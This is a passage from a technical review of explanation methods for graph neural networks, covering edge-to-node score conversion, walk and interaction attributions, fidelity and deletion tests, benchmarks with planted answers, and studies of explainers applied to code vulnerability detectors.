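Ganz and colleagues also wanted to know which types of edge mattered. For most methods, they scored each edge by the harmonic mean of its two end nodes' scores. If the node scores themselves came from edges, this completes a round trip, which does not generally return the original values. With harmonic means in both directions, the integrated gradients scores of the four-node example change as follows:

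| | C–P | C–Q | C–R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original edge scores | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one round trip | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| After two round trips | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

C–P starts with four times the relevance of C–Q, but has less than twice as much after one conversion to node scores and back. Further conversions bring all three edges towards 0.67. The differences shrink in the conversion back to edges, when the harmonic mean combines the scores of P, Q and R with C's score. Before that step, the score of each of these three nodes is still the exact relevance of its only edge. In the ring, the equal split has already removed the differences by then, so no formula could restore them.

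The harmonic mean depends only on the end nodes, so a syntax edge and a data flow edge between the same two nodes always get the same score, which affects the comparison of edge types. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer kept their own edge scores. GNNExplainer can distinguish such edges if it learns a separate mask value for each, but PGExplainer cannot, because it predicts an edge's score from the embeddings of its two end nodes. Some of the differences between GNNExplainer and the converted methods may therefore come from the conversion.

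### Effects that need several edges

Edge scores can themselves omit something important. Consider three networks that read a triangle and output 0 when it has no edges:

| Network | Output with three edges | With two | With one | Shapley value of each edge | Removal score of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all three edges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Adds 1/3 for each edge | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
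| Needs any one edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three networks, and so are the node scores after an equal split. The split loses nothing in a triangle, so the information that distinguishes the networks was already missing from the edge scores. Removal scores distinguish the networks, but they give every edge 0 in the third, where the edges are the only reason for the output.

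Adding up single-edge scores can also give wrong predictions. In the four-node example, the gradient scores of 4, 1 and 1 suggest that deleting C–P and C–Q would lower the output by 5, but the output is only 3.

Wang and colleagues measure this kind of error. They change the graph at random, compare the change in output that an explanation predicts with the real change, and average the squared differences. Their own explanation method, KEC, fits a formula that is not linear in the edges:

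$$p(X,A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^\top N(A^k)\,X w_k$$

Here $e$ selects the node whose prediction needs explaining, $N$ normalises the matrix, and $w_k$ holds the fitted weights for nodes $k$ steps away. These were the errors when they dropped edges with a probability of one half:

| Explanation | Cora (citations) | BA-Shapes (artificial graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 1.57 |
| Fitted linear model | 0.45 | 0.33 |
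| GNNExplainer | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| KEC | 0.06 | 0.50 |

KEC was much more accurate on Cora, but the linear model did better on BA-Shapes. The linear model was meant to be the best possible linear explanation, yet the gradient, which is also linear, beat it on Cora, so the fit, which used 200 samples, must have been imperfect. Even so, the gap between 0.38 and 0.06 is large.

KEC's final output to the user is the gradient of its formula, which is again one number per edge. Its accuracy was measured for the whole formula, so a user who sees only the edge scores doesn't get the full benefit.

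### Scoring walks

GNN-LRP keeps joint effects by scoring walks. Schnake and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion in the edge weights. In a network with $T$ layers, ReLUs and no biases, they expand the output around a copy of the graph whose weights are almost zero. Only the terms of order $T$ remain, and each belongs to a bag of $T$ edges, in which an edge can occur more than once:

$$R_B = \frac{1}{\alpha_B!}\,\frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_1 \cdots \partial \lambda_T}\,\lambda_1 \cdots \lambda_T$$

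The $\lambda$s are the weights of the edges in the bag, and $\alpha_B!$ corrects for repeated edges. An edge that occurs twice contributes a factor of 2! = 2. The output of the four-node example is $a^2 + ab + ac$. The bag that contains C–P twice has a second derivative of 2, so its relevance is 2/2 = 1. The bags {C–P, C–Q} and {C–P, C–R} also have a relevance of 1 each, and the three relevances add up to the output.

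A bag does not record the order of its edges, whereas a walk does. High-order derivatives are also difficult to compute for large networks, so GNN-LRP calculates the relevance of each walk step by step:

1. Start with the relevance of the walk's last node in the last layer.
2. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to pass it back through one message-passing step, but keep only the part that reaches the previous node of the walk.
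3. Repeat until the first layer.

In the four-node example, this gives the walk P–C–Q a relevance of 1. The reverse walk, Q–C–P, gets 0 because Q has nothing to send.

The benefit is clearer in the version with self-loops, which outputs 6. Six walks have a relevance of 1 each: P–P–P, P–P–C, P–C–P, P–C–C, P–C–Q and P–C–R. The first uses none of the graph's real edges, so P produces one unit by itself and five through its connections. The input-level node scores (6, 0, 0, 0) do not show this division because each score is the sum over all walks that start at that node.

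Schnake and colleagues describe a sentiment classification network that wrongly labelled a sarcastic sentence as positive. The relevant walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained", so the network had not connected the words that make the sentence sarcastic. A high score for "entertained" alone would not have shown that this connection was missing.

### The cost of walks and the evidence for them

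GNN-LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. ReVeal has eight message-passing steps, so its median-sized graph would have almost six million walks if every node had the average of 3.4 outgoing edges. Ganz and colleagues sampled walks, and their results varied with the sample.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, greatly reduce the computation needed to find the most relevant walks. Their search moves backwards through the layers and keeps only the best route from each unit to the output, so the computation grows linearly with the number of layers. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons but approximate for walks through nodes, because many weak routes through a node's neurons can add up to a strong one. They report that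 the approximation was accurate in their experiments. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* had already solved the related problem of adding up the relevance of all walks inside a chosen subgraph.

To test GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues started with an empty graph and added nodes in the order that each explanation predicted would raise the output fastest. The results are averages of the output during this process, so higher is better. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how much of GNN-LRP's advantage over a random order the node scores achieved:

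| Network | Random order | Node scores from LRP | GNNExplainer | GNN-LRP | Share achieved by node scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 0.75 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 2.72 | 78% |
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 1.39 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 87% |
| Artificial graphs, spectral | 0.04 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 2.29 | 60% |
| Sentiment | 15.27 | 19.58 | 20.23 | 20.05 | 90% |
| Molecules, energy | 8.00 | 10.39 | 10.41 | 10.47 | 97% |
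| Molecules, dipole moment | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 69% |
| Images | 7.90 | 13.18 | – | 14.04 | 86% |

Both the node scores and the walk scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much is lost by reducing to nodes. The loss was small for energy and considerable for the spectral network and the dipole moment. GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP on sentiment. In a second test, which removed nodes while trying to keep the output stable, GNN-LRP performed best on every network.

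Node scores suit the task of adding whole nodes, so the loss could be greater for questions about particular connections. Schnake and colleagues also point out that adding one node at a time can underestimate walk-based methods, because a group of nodes may matter only once it is complete.

### Interactions between nodes

Game theory offers another way to record joint effects. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, start from Möbius interactions, which give every group $S$ the part of the output that no smaller group inside it can explain:

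$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T)$$

where $\nu(T)$ is the output when only the players in $T$ are present. With the edges of the triangle as players, the network that needs all three edges has a single nonzero interaction, 1 for the full group. The additive network has 1/3 for each edge and nothing else. The network that needs any one edge has 1 for each edge, −1 for each pair and 1 for the full group, where the negative values reflect redundancy.

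Muschalik and colleagues instead use nodes as players, replacing the features of absent nodes with the graph's average and leaving all edges in place. This does not measure the joint effect of edges. The four-node network is linear in its features, so it has no interactions between nodes, even though each of its walks depends on two steps along edges.

Directly calculating all interactions among 30 atoms takes about a billion runs of the network. The GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm needed 7,693 for one such molecule. A node's final numbers depend only on nodes within reach of the message-passing steps, so the algorithm can treat the interaction of any group that doesn't fit inside one such neighbourhood as 0. This requires a linear readout. In a network trained with a nonlinear readout, interactions appeared between atoms that were further apart. The speed-up also shrinks with more layers. For the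 Mutagenicity molecules, it fell from a factor of about 100,000 with one layer to about 100 with three.

The examples are consistent with known chemistry. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring. In a molecule that the network correctly classified as mutagenic, the interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did. Single-atom scores would have spread these effects over the atoms involved.

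### Grouping edges before scoring them

Nitro groups are also the main example in Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*. They argue that the two bonds of a nitro group together contribute more than the sum of their separate effects. Their method, SeeExplainer, therefore groups nodes first and scores the groups:

1. Choose the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most edges as centres and assign every other node to a nearby centre.
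2. Split a group in two if the ratios of edges to nodes in the two parts add up to more than the ratio in the whole group.
3. Delete each group, and each edge between groups, and record how far the output falls.
4. Keep everything whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average single edge does.

SeeExplainer had the highest overall fidelity on all ten data sets. For a GCN on Mutagenicity, it scored 87.7%, compared with 57.7% for EiG-Search. On DHFR, another set of molecules, the margin was under one percentage point. The comparison did not include GNN-LRP or SubgraphX.

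These results do not show that the method detects joint effects. The groups depend only on the graph, so two networks that use the same molecule differently get the same groups. In the four-node example, P, Q and R tie for second place as centres, and the tie-break decides whether P shares a group with C. The threshold also favours large groups. If each edge contributes 0.01 and the effects add up, deleting a group with five edges lowers the output by at least 0.05, five times the threshold, without any joint effect.

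Chen and colleagues also argue that a complete explanation is worth more than the sum of its parts. On the MUTAG molecules, the complete explanations for one network had an overall fidelity of 64.2%, while the groups alone scored 16.1% and the edges between them 11.5%. This gap of 36.6 points is not by itself evidence of synergy, because overall fidelity produces such a gap even when effects are purely additive. The measure subtracts the output for the rest of the graph, and when the two parts are tested separately, each is included in the rest for the other. For an additive network, the gap equals the full graph's output minus the empty graph's.

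### When a summary is enough

The reason to use node scores is that the alternatives are often too detailed to read. A ring of six atoms has six node scores, but it has 162 walks in a three-layer network with self-loops. Schnake and colleagues had to spread their explanation of paracetamol's dipole moment over several pictures, one for each number of edges in a walk. Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of Möbius interactions is difficult to interpret, and let the user limit the size of the groups.

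For the triangle network that needs all three edges, a common version of Shapley interactions restricted to pairs gives each pair of edges 1/2 and each single edge −1/6. The scores add up to 1, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that each edge counts against the prediction.

A summary by node may therefore serve the user better, if it comes with a statement of what it omits. The program already has the edge scores, so it can calculate how much is lost when each edge's score is split equally between its two nodes. Of all the sets of edge scores that would produce the same node scores, it finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. The lost share is the sum of squared differences between this set and the real edge scores, divided by the sum of squares of the real edge scores. It is 50% for the first two rows of the ring and 0% for the third.

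Edge scores may not contain joint effects, so these need a separate check. A simple check is to compare the sum of the removal scores with the effect of removing all the edges at once. Removing all the edges lowers the output by 1 in each of the three triangle networks, but the sums are 3, 1 and 0. A sum that is too high indicates that edges depend on one another, and one that is too low indicates that they can replace one another. In a larger graph these two effects can cancel, so a matching sum is weaker evidence that joint effects are absent than a mismatch is that they are present.

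## Testing node scores by deletion and against known answers

Node scores can add up to the prediction and still highlight the wrong nodes. Researchers mostly check the scores either by deleting the highest-scored parts of the graph and seeing how the output changes, or by using graphs in which they already know which parts matter. Graphs complicate both tests.

### Fidelity

Fidelity measures put a number on the effect of deletion. Let $S_i$ be the explanation of graph $G_i$, for example its five highest-scored nodes and the edges between them. Shokouhinejad and colleagues use the common pair of formulas, which average over $N$ graphs:

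$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big)$$

Fidelity⁺ measures how much the model's output changes when the explanation is deleted, so a good explanation should score high. Fidelity⁻ measures the change when only the explanation is kept, so a good explanation should score low. Other versions count how often the predicted class changes. Ganz and colleagues' descriptive accuracy is a deletion test for code, like Fidelity⁺.

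In the four-node example, three possible explanations score as follows:

| Nodes in the explanation | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 3 |
| P and C | 3 | 2 |
| P, C and Q | 3 | 1 |

Fidelity⁺ is the same for these explanations, because deleting C alone brings the output to 0. Fidelity⁻ is best for the largest explanation, and the complete graph would get a perfect 0, so Fidelity⁻ is only useful for comparing explanations of the same size.

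EiG-Search defines overall fidelity as Fidelity⁺ minus Fidelity⁻. The characterization score is a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity⁺ and 1 − Fidelity⁻. Overall fidelity is 0 whenever the two measures are equal, but the characterization score, with equal weights, is 0.18 when both are 0.9 and 0.5 when both are 0.5.

The names also cause confusion. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fidelity⁺ both as the change after removing the important parts and as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. The second description normally applies to Fidelity⁻, so comparing results across papers requires checking the formula each one uses.

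### Deleting a node or erasing its features

A test can remove a node by deleting it, which also deletes its edges, or by setting its features to zero, which leaves the edges in place. The four-node network, which normally outputs 3, responds very differently to the two:

| Node | Output after setting its feature to zero | Output after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 2 |
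| R | 3 | 2 |

Gradient times input ranks P first, while integrated gradients on the edges, followed by an equal split, ranks C first. Gradient times input scores 3 and the edge-based method scores 0 when the test zeroes the feature of each method's top node, but they score the same when the test deletes that node.

If the test keeps only the top two nodes and deletes the rest, P and C remain under the edge-based ranking, and the output is 1. Gradient times input has a three-way tie for second place, and if the tie-break picks Q or R, the output is 0. In that case the edge-based method does better on this test, although the network and the scores are the same.

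Deletion also changes the degrees of the remaining nodes. Suppose each node averages its neighbours' numbers instead of adding them, which gives an output of 1. Deleting Q removes Q's final number, 1/3. But C now has two neighbours instead of three, so its average after the first step rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and P and R end up with 1/2 each. The output is still 1. Q seems to have contributed nothing, but only because the loss of its number was cancelled by the increase in P's and R's.

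In deletion tests, removing a node with many edges tends to change the model's output more, because its edges are removed too. Conversion rules that sum edge relevance also favour these nodes. Ranking nodes by number of edges would therefore be a more demanding baseline than the random order most studies use.

A similar choice arises for edges. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, distinguish hard removal, which takes edges and nodes out of the graph, from soft removal, which sets edge weights to zero and keeps all the nodes. If the readout is an average, keeping only P and C in the four-node example gives 1/2 under hard removal but 1/4 under soft removal, because soft removal still counts Q and R as nodes. On five of their six data sets, the set of three methods with the highest fidelity differed between hard and soft removal.

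### Graphs unlike the training data

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, raise a more basic objection to deletion. They trained a network to recognise whether a graph contains a clique, a group of nodes that are all joined to each other. When they deleted edges one at a time, the edge with the largest effect was not in a clique. Deleting it had split the graph in two, and the network had been trained only on connected graphs. The change in output probably reflected this unfamiliar input rather than the edge's importance.

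They conclude that explanations should only use graphs that follow the training distribution. Their own method, CoGE, never deletes anything. It compares the graph with real graphs of the same class and of other classes, and looks for the nodes that make it similar to the former and different from the latter. They tested it on artificial trees with either a cycle or a clique attached. The scores are the share of the correct edges that each method found:

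| Method | Cycles | Cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Deleting each node's edges | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Deletion was no better than chance for cycles, as we would expect if the objection is right. But sensitivity analysis, which uses gradients and deletes nothing, did equally badly, so damaged graphs can't be the whole explanation.

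The objection applies to tests as well as to explanation methods. The network may be unreliable on a damaged graph, so its output may fall even if the deleted nodes were unimportant. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) provides direct evidence of the shift. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to reduce each graph to two numbers. On those numbers, both the explanations and the graphs left after deleting them were clearly separate from the original graphs.

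Its remedy is to keep a random selection of the other edges along with the explanation. Keeping 90% of them removed most of the shift, but it also makes the difference between explanations smaller. In the four-node example, keeping only the edge C–P loses 2 units of output, and keeping only C–Q loses 3. If every other edge is also kept with a probability of 0.9, the average losses are 0.2 and 0.39. The better explanation still has the smaller loss, but noise could easily hide the difference.

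Amara and colleagues propose retraining instead. For each explanation method, they delete the top-ranked 10% of edges from all training and test graphs, continue training the network on the damaged graphs, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. Because the network has now trained on damaged graphs, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted edges carried information.

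The best evidence for retraining comes from artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. When the researchers deleted the irrelevant edges first, accuracy still fell unless they retrained the model.

Their other evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares reference explanations of different sizes, and larger ones tend to score better on Fidelity⁻. On four of the five data sets with known answers, the correct edges scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on a measure based on Fidelity⁻. On a set of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the best-scoring explanation contained every edge except the correct ones. But the correct edges made up about a quarter of each digit graph, so that explanation kept about three times as many edges.

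Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network recognises toxic molecules by their nitro groups, but another feature of the same molecules predicts toxicity equally well. After the nitro groups are deleted, the retrained network can switch to the other feature, and a correct explanation of the original network looks useless. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide a drop in accuracy. In their results, deleting edges in a random order reduced accuracy about as much as deleting them in the correct order on every data set with known answers except Benzene. Their finding that integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and several other methods were no better than random is therefore weak evidence about the quality of those methods.

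An easier remedy is to keep the explanation connected. Shokouhinejad and colleagues trained a network to detect malware from control flow graphs, which are normally connected. They compared explanations made of the highest-scored edges with explanations that grow outwards from the single best edge. For GNNExplainer, the connected version nearly doubled the network's accuracy on the explanation alone at most explanation sizes. Both versions used the same edge scores, so much of GNNExplainer's poor result came from using disconnected edges rather than from the scores.

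### Planted answers

Tests with known answers can leave the graph intact. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind in 2020. One of their tasks is to decide whether a molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The dataset has equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only one, or neither, so a network can't succeed by looking for only one group. A good explanation should give the atoms of both groups the highest scores. If a molecule contains a group twice, either copy counts as correct.

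Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct atom scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. CAM and integrated gradients did best, and attention did poorly.

The answers consist only of atoms, so the benchmark has to convert edge scores to atom scores. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues split each edge's score equally between its two atoms. This works well inside a benzene ring, where both atoms are part of the answer. If a method gives a high score to the bond that attaches the ring to the rest of the molecule, half of that score goes to an atom outside the answer, and the method loses accuracy.

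These edge scores describe bond features, not the presence of the bonds. The baseline for integrated gradients, for example, replaces every atom and bond type with "unspecified" but leaves the connections in place. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that the benchmark considers only features, although explaining a GNN also means finding the relevant subgraph.

A planted answer determines the labels, but a network may predict them correctly in some other way. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested for this by training networks to recognise one chemical group while a second group appeared alongside it more and more often. The networks increasingly responded to the pair, so a faithful explanation should have begun highlighting both groups. CAM and integrated gradients did this most reliably for two of the simpler architectures. Explanations also became less accurate late in training,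 even when the network's predictions did not get worse, so an explanation's accuracy depends partly on the network being explained.

Other benchmarks use different kinds of answer. In Faber and colleagues' benchmarks of trees and cliques, the answers are edges, and all nodes have identical features, so only the structure can explain the class. The generator in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* provides separate answers for nodes, features and edges. Amara and colleagues use their retraining procedure to check the answers themselves, because planted edges are a poor standard if deleting them does not lower accuracy. For code, researchers can look for real failures by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs.

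### When the answer is edges and the explanation is nodes

Comparing node scores with a planted set of edges requires converting either the scores to edge scores or the edges to nodes, and both conversions can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the four-node example with the extra edge P–Q, suppose the correct answer is the path P–C–Q, made up of the edges C–P and C–Q.

Suppose an explanation gives P, C and Q a score of 1 and R a score of 0. Faber and colleagues score an edge by adding the scores of its two ends, so the edges C–P, C–Q and P–Q all get 2. Breaking the tie at random finds only two thirds of the correct edges on average, even though the explanation identifies exactly the right nodes.

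Converting the answer from edges to nodes makes the test too easy to pass. The correct nodes are P, C and Q. An edge explanation consisting of C–P and P–Q covers the same three nodes and gets a perfect score, although one of its two edges is wrong. In the ring K–L–M–N, the answer might be the edges K–L and M–N. All four nodes then belong to the answer, so no ranking of nodes can be wrong.

Most benchmarks happen not to include these cases. A house, a cycle, a clique or a benzene ring normally includes every edge between its nodes, so choosing the nodes also determines the edges. This makes the comparison fair, but good results on such benchmarks don't show that node scores are adequate for graphs where the choice of edge matters, such as code graphs with parallel edges.

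### Scoring features and edges separately

The pertinence measure of Nerini and colleagues, which compares a method's ranking with random orders, needs neither planted answers nor conversions. Its exact definition matters for reading results such as GNNExplainer's 0.90 on features and 0.54 on edges:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[C_{\text{method}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\big]$$

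Here $C(k)$ is the output after $k$ changes to the graph, and $K$ is the number of changes the method needs to alter the prediction, capped at 100. The final score is the average over many random orders.

A tie counts as a failure, which matters a lot for small graphs. Suppose the four-node network changes its prediction when the output falls below 1.5. The best ranking puts C–P first, and deleting that edge changes the prediction immediately. A random order also starts with C–P a third of the time, so even the best ranking scores 0.67. The six possible rankings average 0.28, not 0.5. Nerini and colleagues recognise that ties can push scores below 0.5, but in their practical guidelines they still advise rejecting explanations that score below it. That advice is too strict when a node has only a few edges.

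A more important limit for anyone who wants node scores is that the feature test keeps the features of the node being classified separate but combines those of all the other nodes. For each feature, it takes the highest score among these other nodes, then replaces the feature in all of them at once with values from a typical example of another class. The pertinence of 0.94 that integrated gradients reached on features therefore shows that it finds the right features, but not whether it finds the right neighbours.

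A second measure, effective compactness, is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction. Lower is better:

| Method | Feature changes | Edge deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| GraphMask | 82.6 | 61.4 |

GNNExplainer's edges look much better here than expected from its pertinence of 0.54. One reason may be that some nodes get the same score under every method, which reduces the differences between methods. If deleting all of a node's edges doesn't change the prediction, its score is the number of edges, so a node with five edges scores 5.

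Gradient methods may outperform GNNExplainer because GNNExplainer's mask mostly reflects the sign of an edge's gradient and not its size, so it ranks edges poorly. This is likelier than the explanation from Nerini and colleagues, who attribute the success of gradient methods to their access to the network's weights and say that GNNExplainer has to rely on random perturbations. That can't be quite right, since GNNExplainer adjusts its mask by gradient descent.

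The sign of the gradient also matters. For edges with a weight of 1, the plain gradient equals gradient times input, yet the saliency method scored only 0.68 on edges, compared with 0.86 for gradient times input. Saliency usually takes the absolute value of the gradient, so it ranks edges that count against the prediction alongside edges that support it.

### Stability and disagreement

Explanations should also not change much when the graph hardly changes. To test this, Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 copies of each of their malware graphs, each with a few nodes or edges missing. They kept the copies for which the network gave the same prediction and a similar internal representation. (The condition printed in the paper would select dissimilar representations, but this is presumably an error.) For each method, they then measured the difference between the highest and lowest fidelity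 across the copies.

Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency had the best fidelity. They also best preserved the network's accuracy when it was given only the explanation, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. The ranges were narrow for Fidelity⁺ and somewhat wider for Fidelity⁻. The paper calls this consistency, but the ranges don't show whether the explanations stay the same or whether different methods agree. An explanation could move to a completely different part of the program and still count as perfectly consistent if its fidelity stayed the same.

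The study comes closest to agreement between methods when it merges the edge rankings of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The merged ranking preserved the network's accuracy slightly better than integrated gradients alone. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both rely on gradients, so they may make the same mistakes.

These results agree with Nerini and colleagues' but contradict those of Amara and colleagues, who ranked GNNExplainer above the gradient methods after retraining. He, Rafiey and colleagues also observe that published comparisons give mixed results. Whether the test retrains the network could explain much of the conflict. A test without retraining measures how the existing network reacts to small changes, which is close to what a gradient measures, while a test with retraining measures whether any information about the class is left in the graph.

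A method with high fidelity may do poorly even on a closely related task. Shin and Shin (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fidelity⁻ for Graph Pruning*, combined the edge scores for all nodes of a graph and permanently deleted the lowest-scored edges to make the graph neural network faster. On the citation network Cora, GNNExplainer had the best Fidelity⁻ of seven methods. For pruning, its average rank was 7.4 or 8.0 out of eight, depending on how they combined the scores, behind a random order. Saliency had almost the same Fidelity⁻ but an average pruning rank of about 2.5.

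The reason may lie in the Fidelity⁻ values, which were about 0.0000002 for both methods, close to rounding error. The test deleted half of the edges, but a two-layer network can only use edges near the node it classifies. If most of the deleted edges were too far away to affect the prediction, almost any method that gives distant edges a low score would have passed.

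## The studies on software vulnerability detectors

An explanation can do well in a deletion test and still miss the right answer. In vulnerability detection, Ganz and colleagues judged explanations by deletion in 2021 and by real program crashes in 2023, and the methods ranked differently on the two tests.

### Three detectors of uneven quality

The 2021 study covers three detectors that predict from a code graph whether code is vulnerable. Devign and ReVeal use code property graphs, which merge a function's syntax tree, control flow graph and program dependence graph, and Devign adds edges that follow the order of the text. BGNN4VD represents Java files as code composite graphs, which combine syntax, control flow and data flow, and passes messages along edges in both directions.

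Ganz and colleagues rebuilt all three, with these results in percent:

| Detector | Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,000 C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, half of them vulnerable | 55.7 | 55.3 | 90.3 | 68.6 |
| ReVeal | C and C++ functions from Chromium and Debian | 84.7 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| BGNN4VD | 2,000 samples from Java projects, half of them vulnerable | 88.1 | 84.1 | 90.1 | 87.0 |

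Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the detector reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

A program that called every function vulnerable would be right half the time on Devign's data and have an F1 of 66.7%, so the rebuilt Devign had learned very little. ReVeal's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because its precision and recall imply that about 18% of the test functions were vulnerable, and a program that called every function safe would be about 82% accurate. Only BGNN4VD did far better than a program that gives every function the same label. Weak detectors limit what any explanation can achieve, since even a perfectly correct explanation of Devign would mostly describe how it guesses.

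### Six criteria

The study applied nine feature-based methods and three graph-specific ones, converted all results to node scores, and added a random ranking as a baseline. It used six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is the loss of accuracy (or of F1, for Devign) after deleting the top-ranked nodes, summarised over deletions of 1% to 75% of the graph.
- Structural robustness is the share of the top 10% of nodes that stay in the top 10% when edges disappear at random.
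- Contrastivity is the difference between the types of node that rank highly in vulnerable code and in safe code.
- Sparsity is high when most node scores are close to zero.
- Stability is the variation between five runs.
- Efficiency is the time needed per graph.

Contrastivity adapts Pope and colleagues' comparison of the nodes that explanations highlight for different classes. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the shares of node type $i$ among the top nodes of vulnerable and safe samples, it equals

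$$\chi^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-y_i)^2}{x_i+y_i}$$

This difference is 0 if the top nodes in vulnerable and safe code have identical shares of each node type, and 1 if they have no type in common. If the top nodes are half function calls and half variable names in vulnerable code, but only variable names in safe code, it is 0.33. The idea is that a useful explanation should highlight different things in the two kinds of code, such as a path from user input to memcpy that exists only in the vulnerable code.

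### Descriptive accuracy

Higher scores are better here:

| Method | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
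| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Ganz and colleagues conclude that all graph-specific methods are inferior to the feature-based ones on this criterion, but their numbers support only the weaker claim that the best method for each detector was feature-based. On ReVeal, eight of the nine feature-based methods scored between 0.10 and 0.14, below both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. On BGNN4VD, GNNExplainer came third of twelve. The best method also differed for each detector, and CAM ranked first on ReVeal but joint last on BGNN4VD.

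A bigger problem is that only CAM beat the random baseline's score of 0.18 on ReVeal. SmoothGrad scored 0.10, even though the researchers had tuned its noise for this criterion on ReVeal.

CAM's high score on ReVeal is also hard to interpret. If ReVeal had classified every function as safe after the deletions, its accuracy would have fallen by only about three percentage points. The fall with CAM was much larger, so ReVeal must have classified many safe functions as vulnerable. Deleting CAM's top nodes therefore disrupted ReVeal's predictions, but this is weak evidence that those nodes were the reason for its correct detections.

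PGExplainer may have performed poorly because it predicts an edge's score from node embeddings, which can become almost identical in deep GNNs. Ganz and colleagues measured the average distance between these embeddings and found 0.21 for Devign, 0.88 for BGNN4VD and 1.0 for ReVeal. The low value for Devign fits PGExplainer's low score there, but nearly every method scored low on Devign, so the link is uncertain.

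### Nearly equal scores on ReVeal

The other criteria suggest why so many methods did worse than random on ReVeal:

| Method on ReVeal | Robustness | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven feature-based methods | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14–0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| CAM | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| PGExplainer | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
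| GNN-LRP | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Seven methods that calculate quite different things produced nearly the same results. The sparsity score is the area under a curve measured at six points. If the area is calculated in the usual way, its minimum is about 0.13, which occurs when all nodes have scores of the same size. A value of 0.14 therefore means that almost every node scored about as high as the top one.

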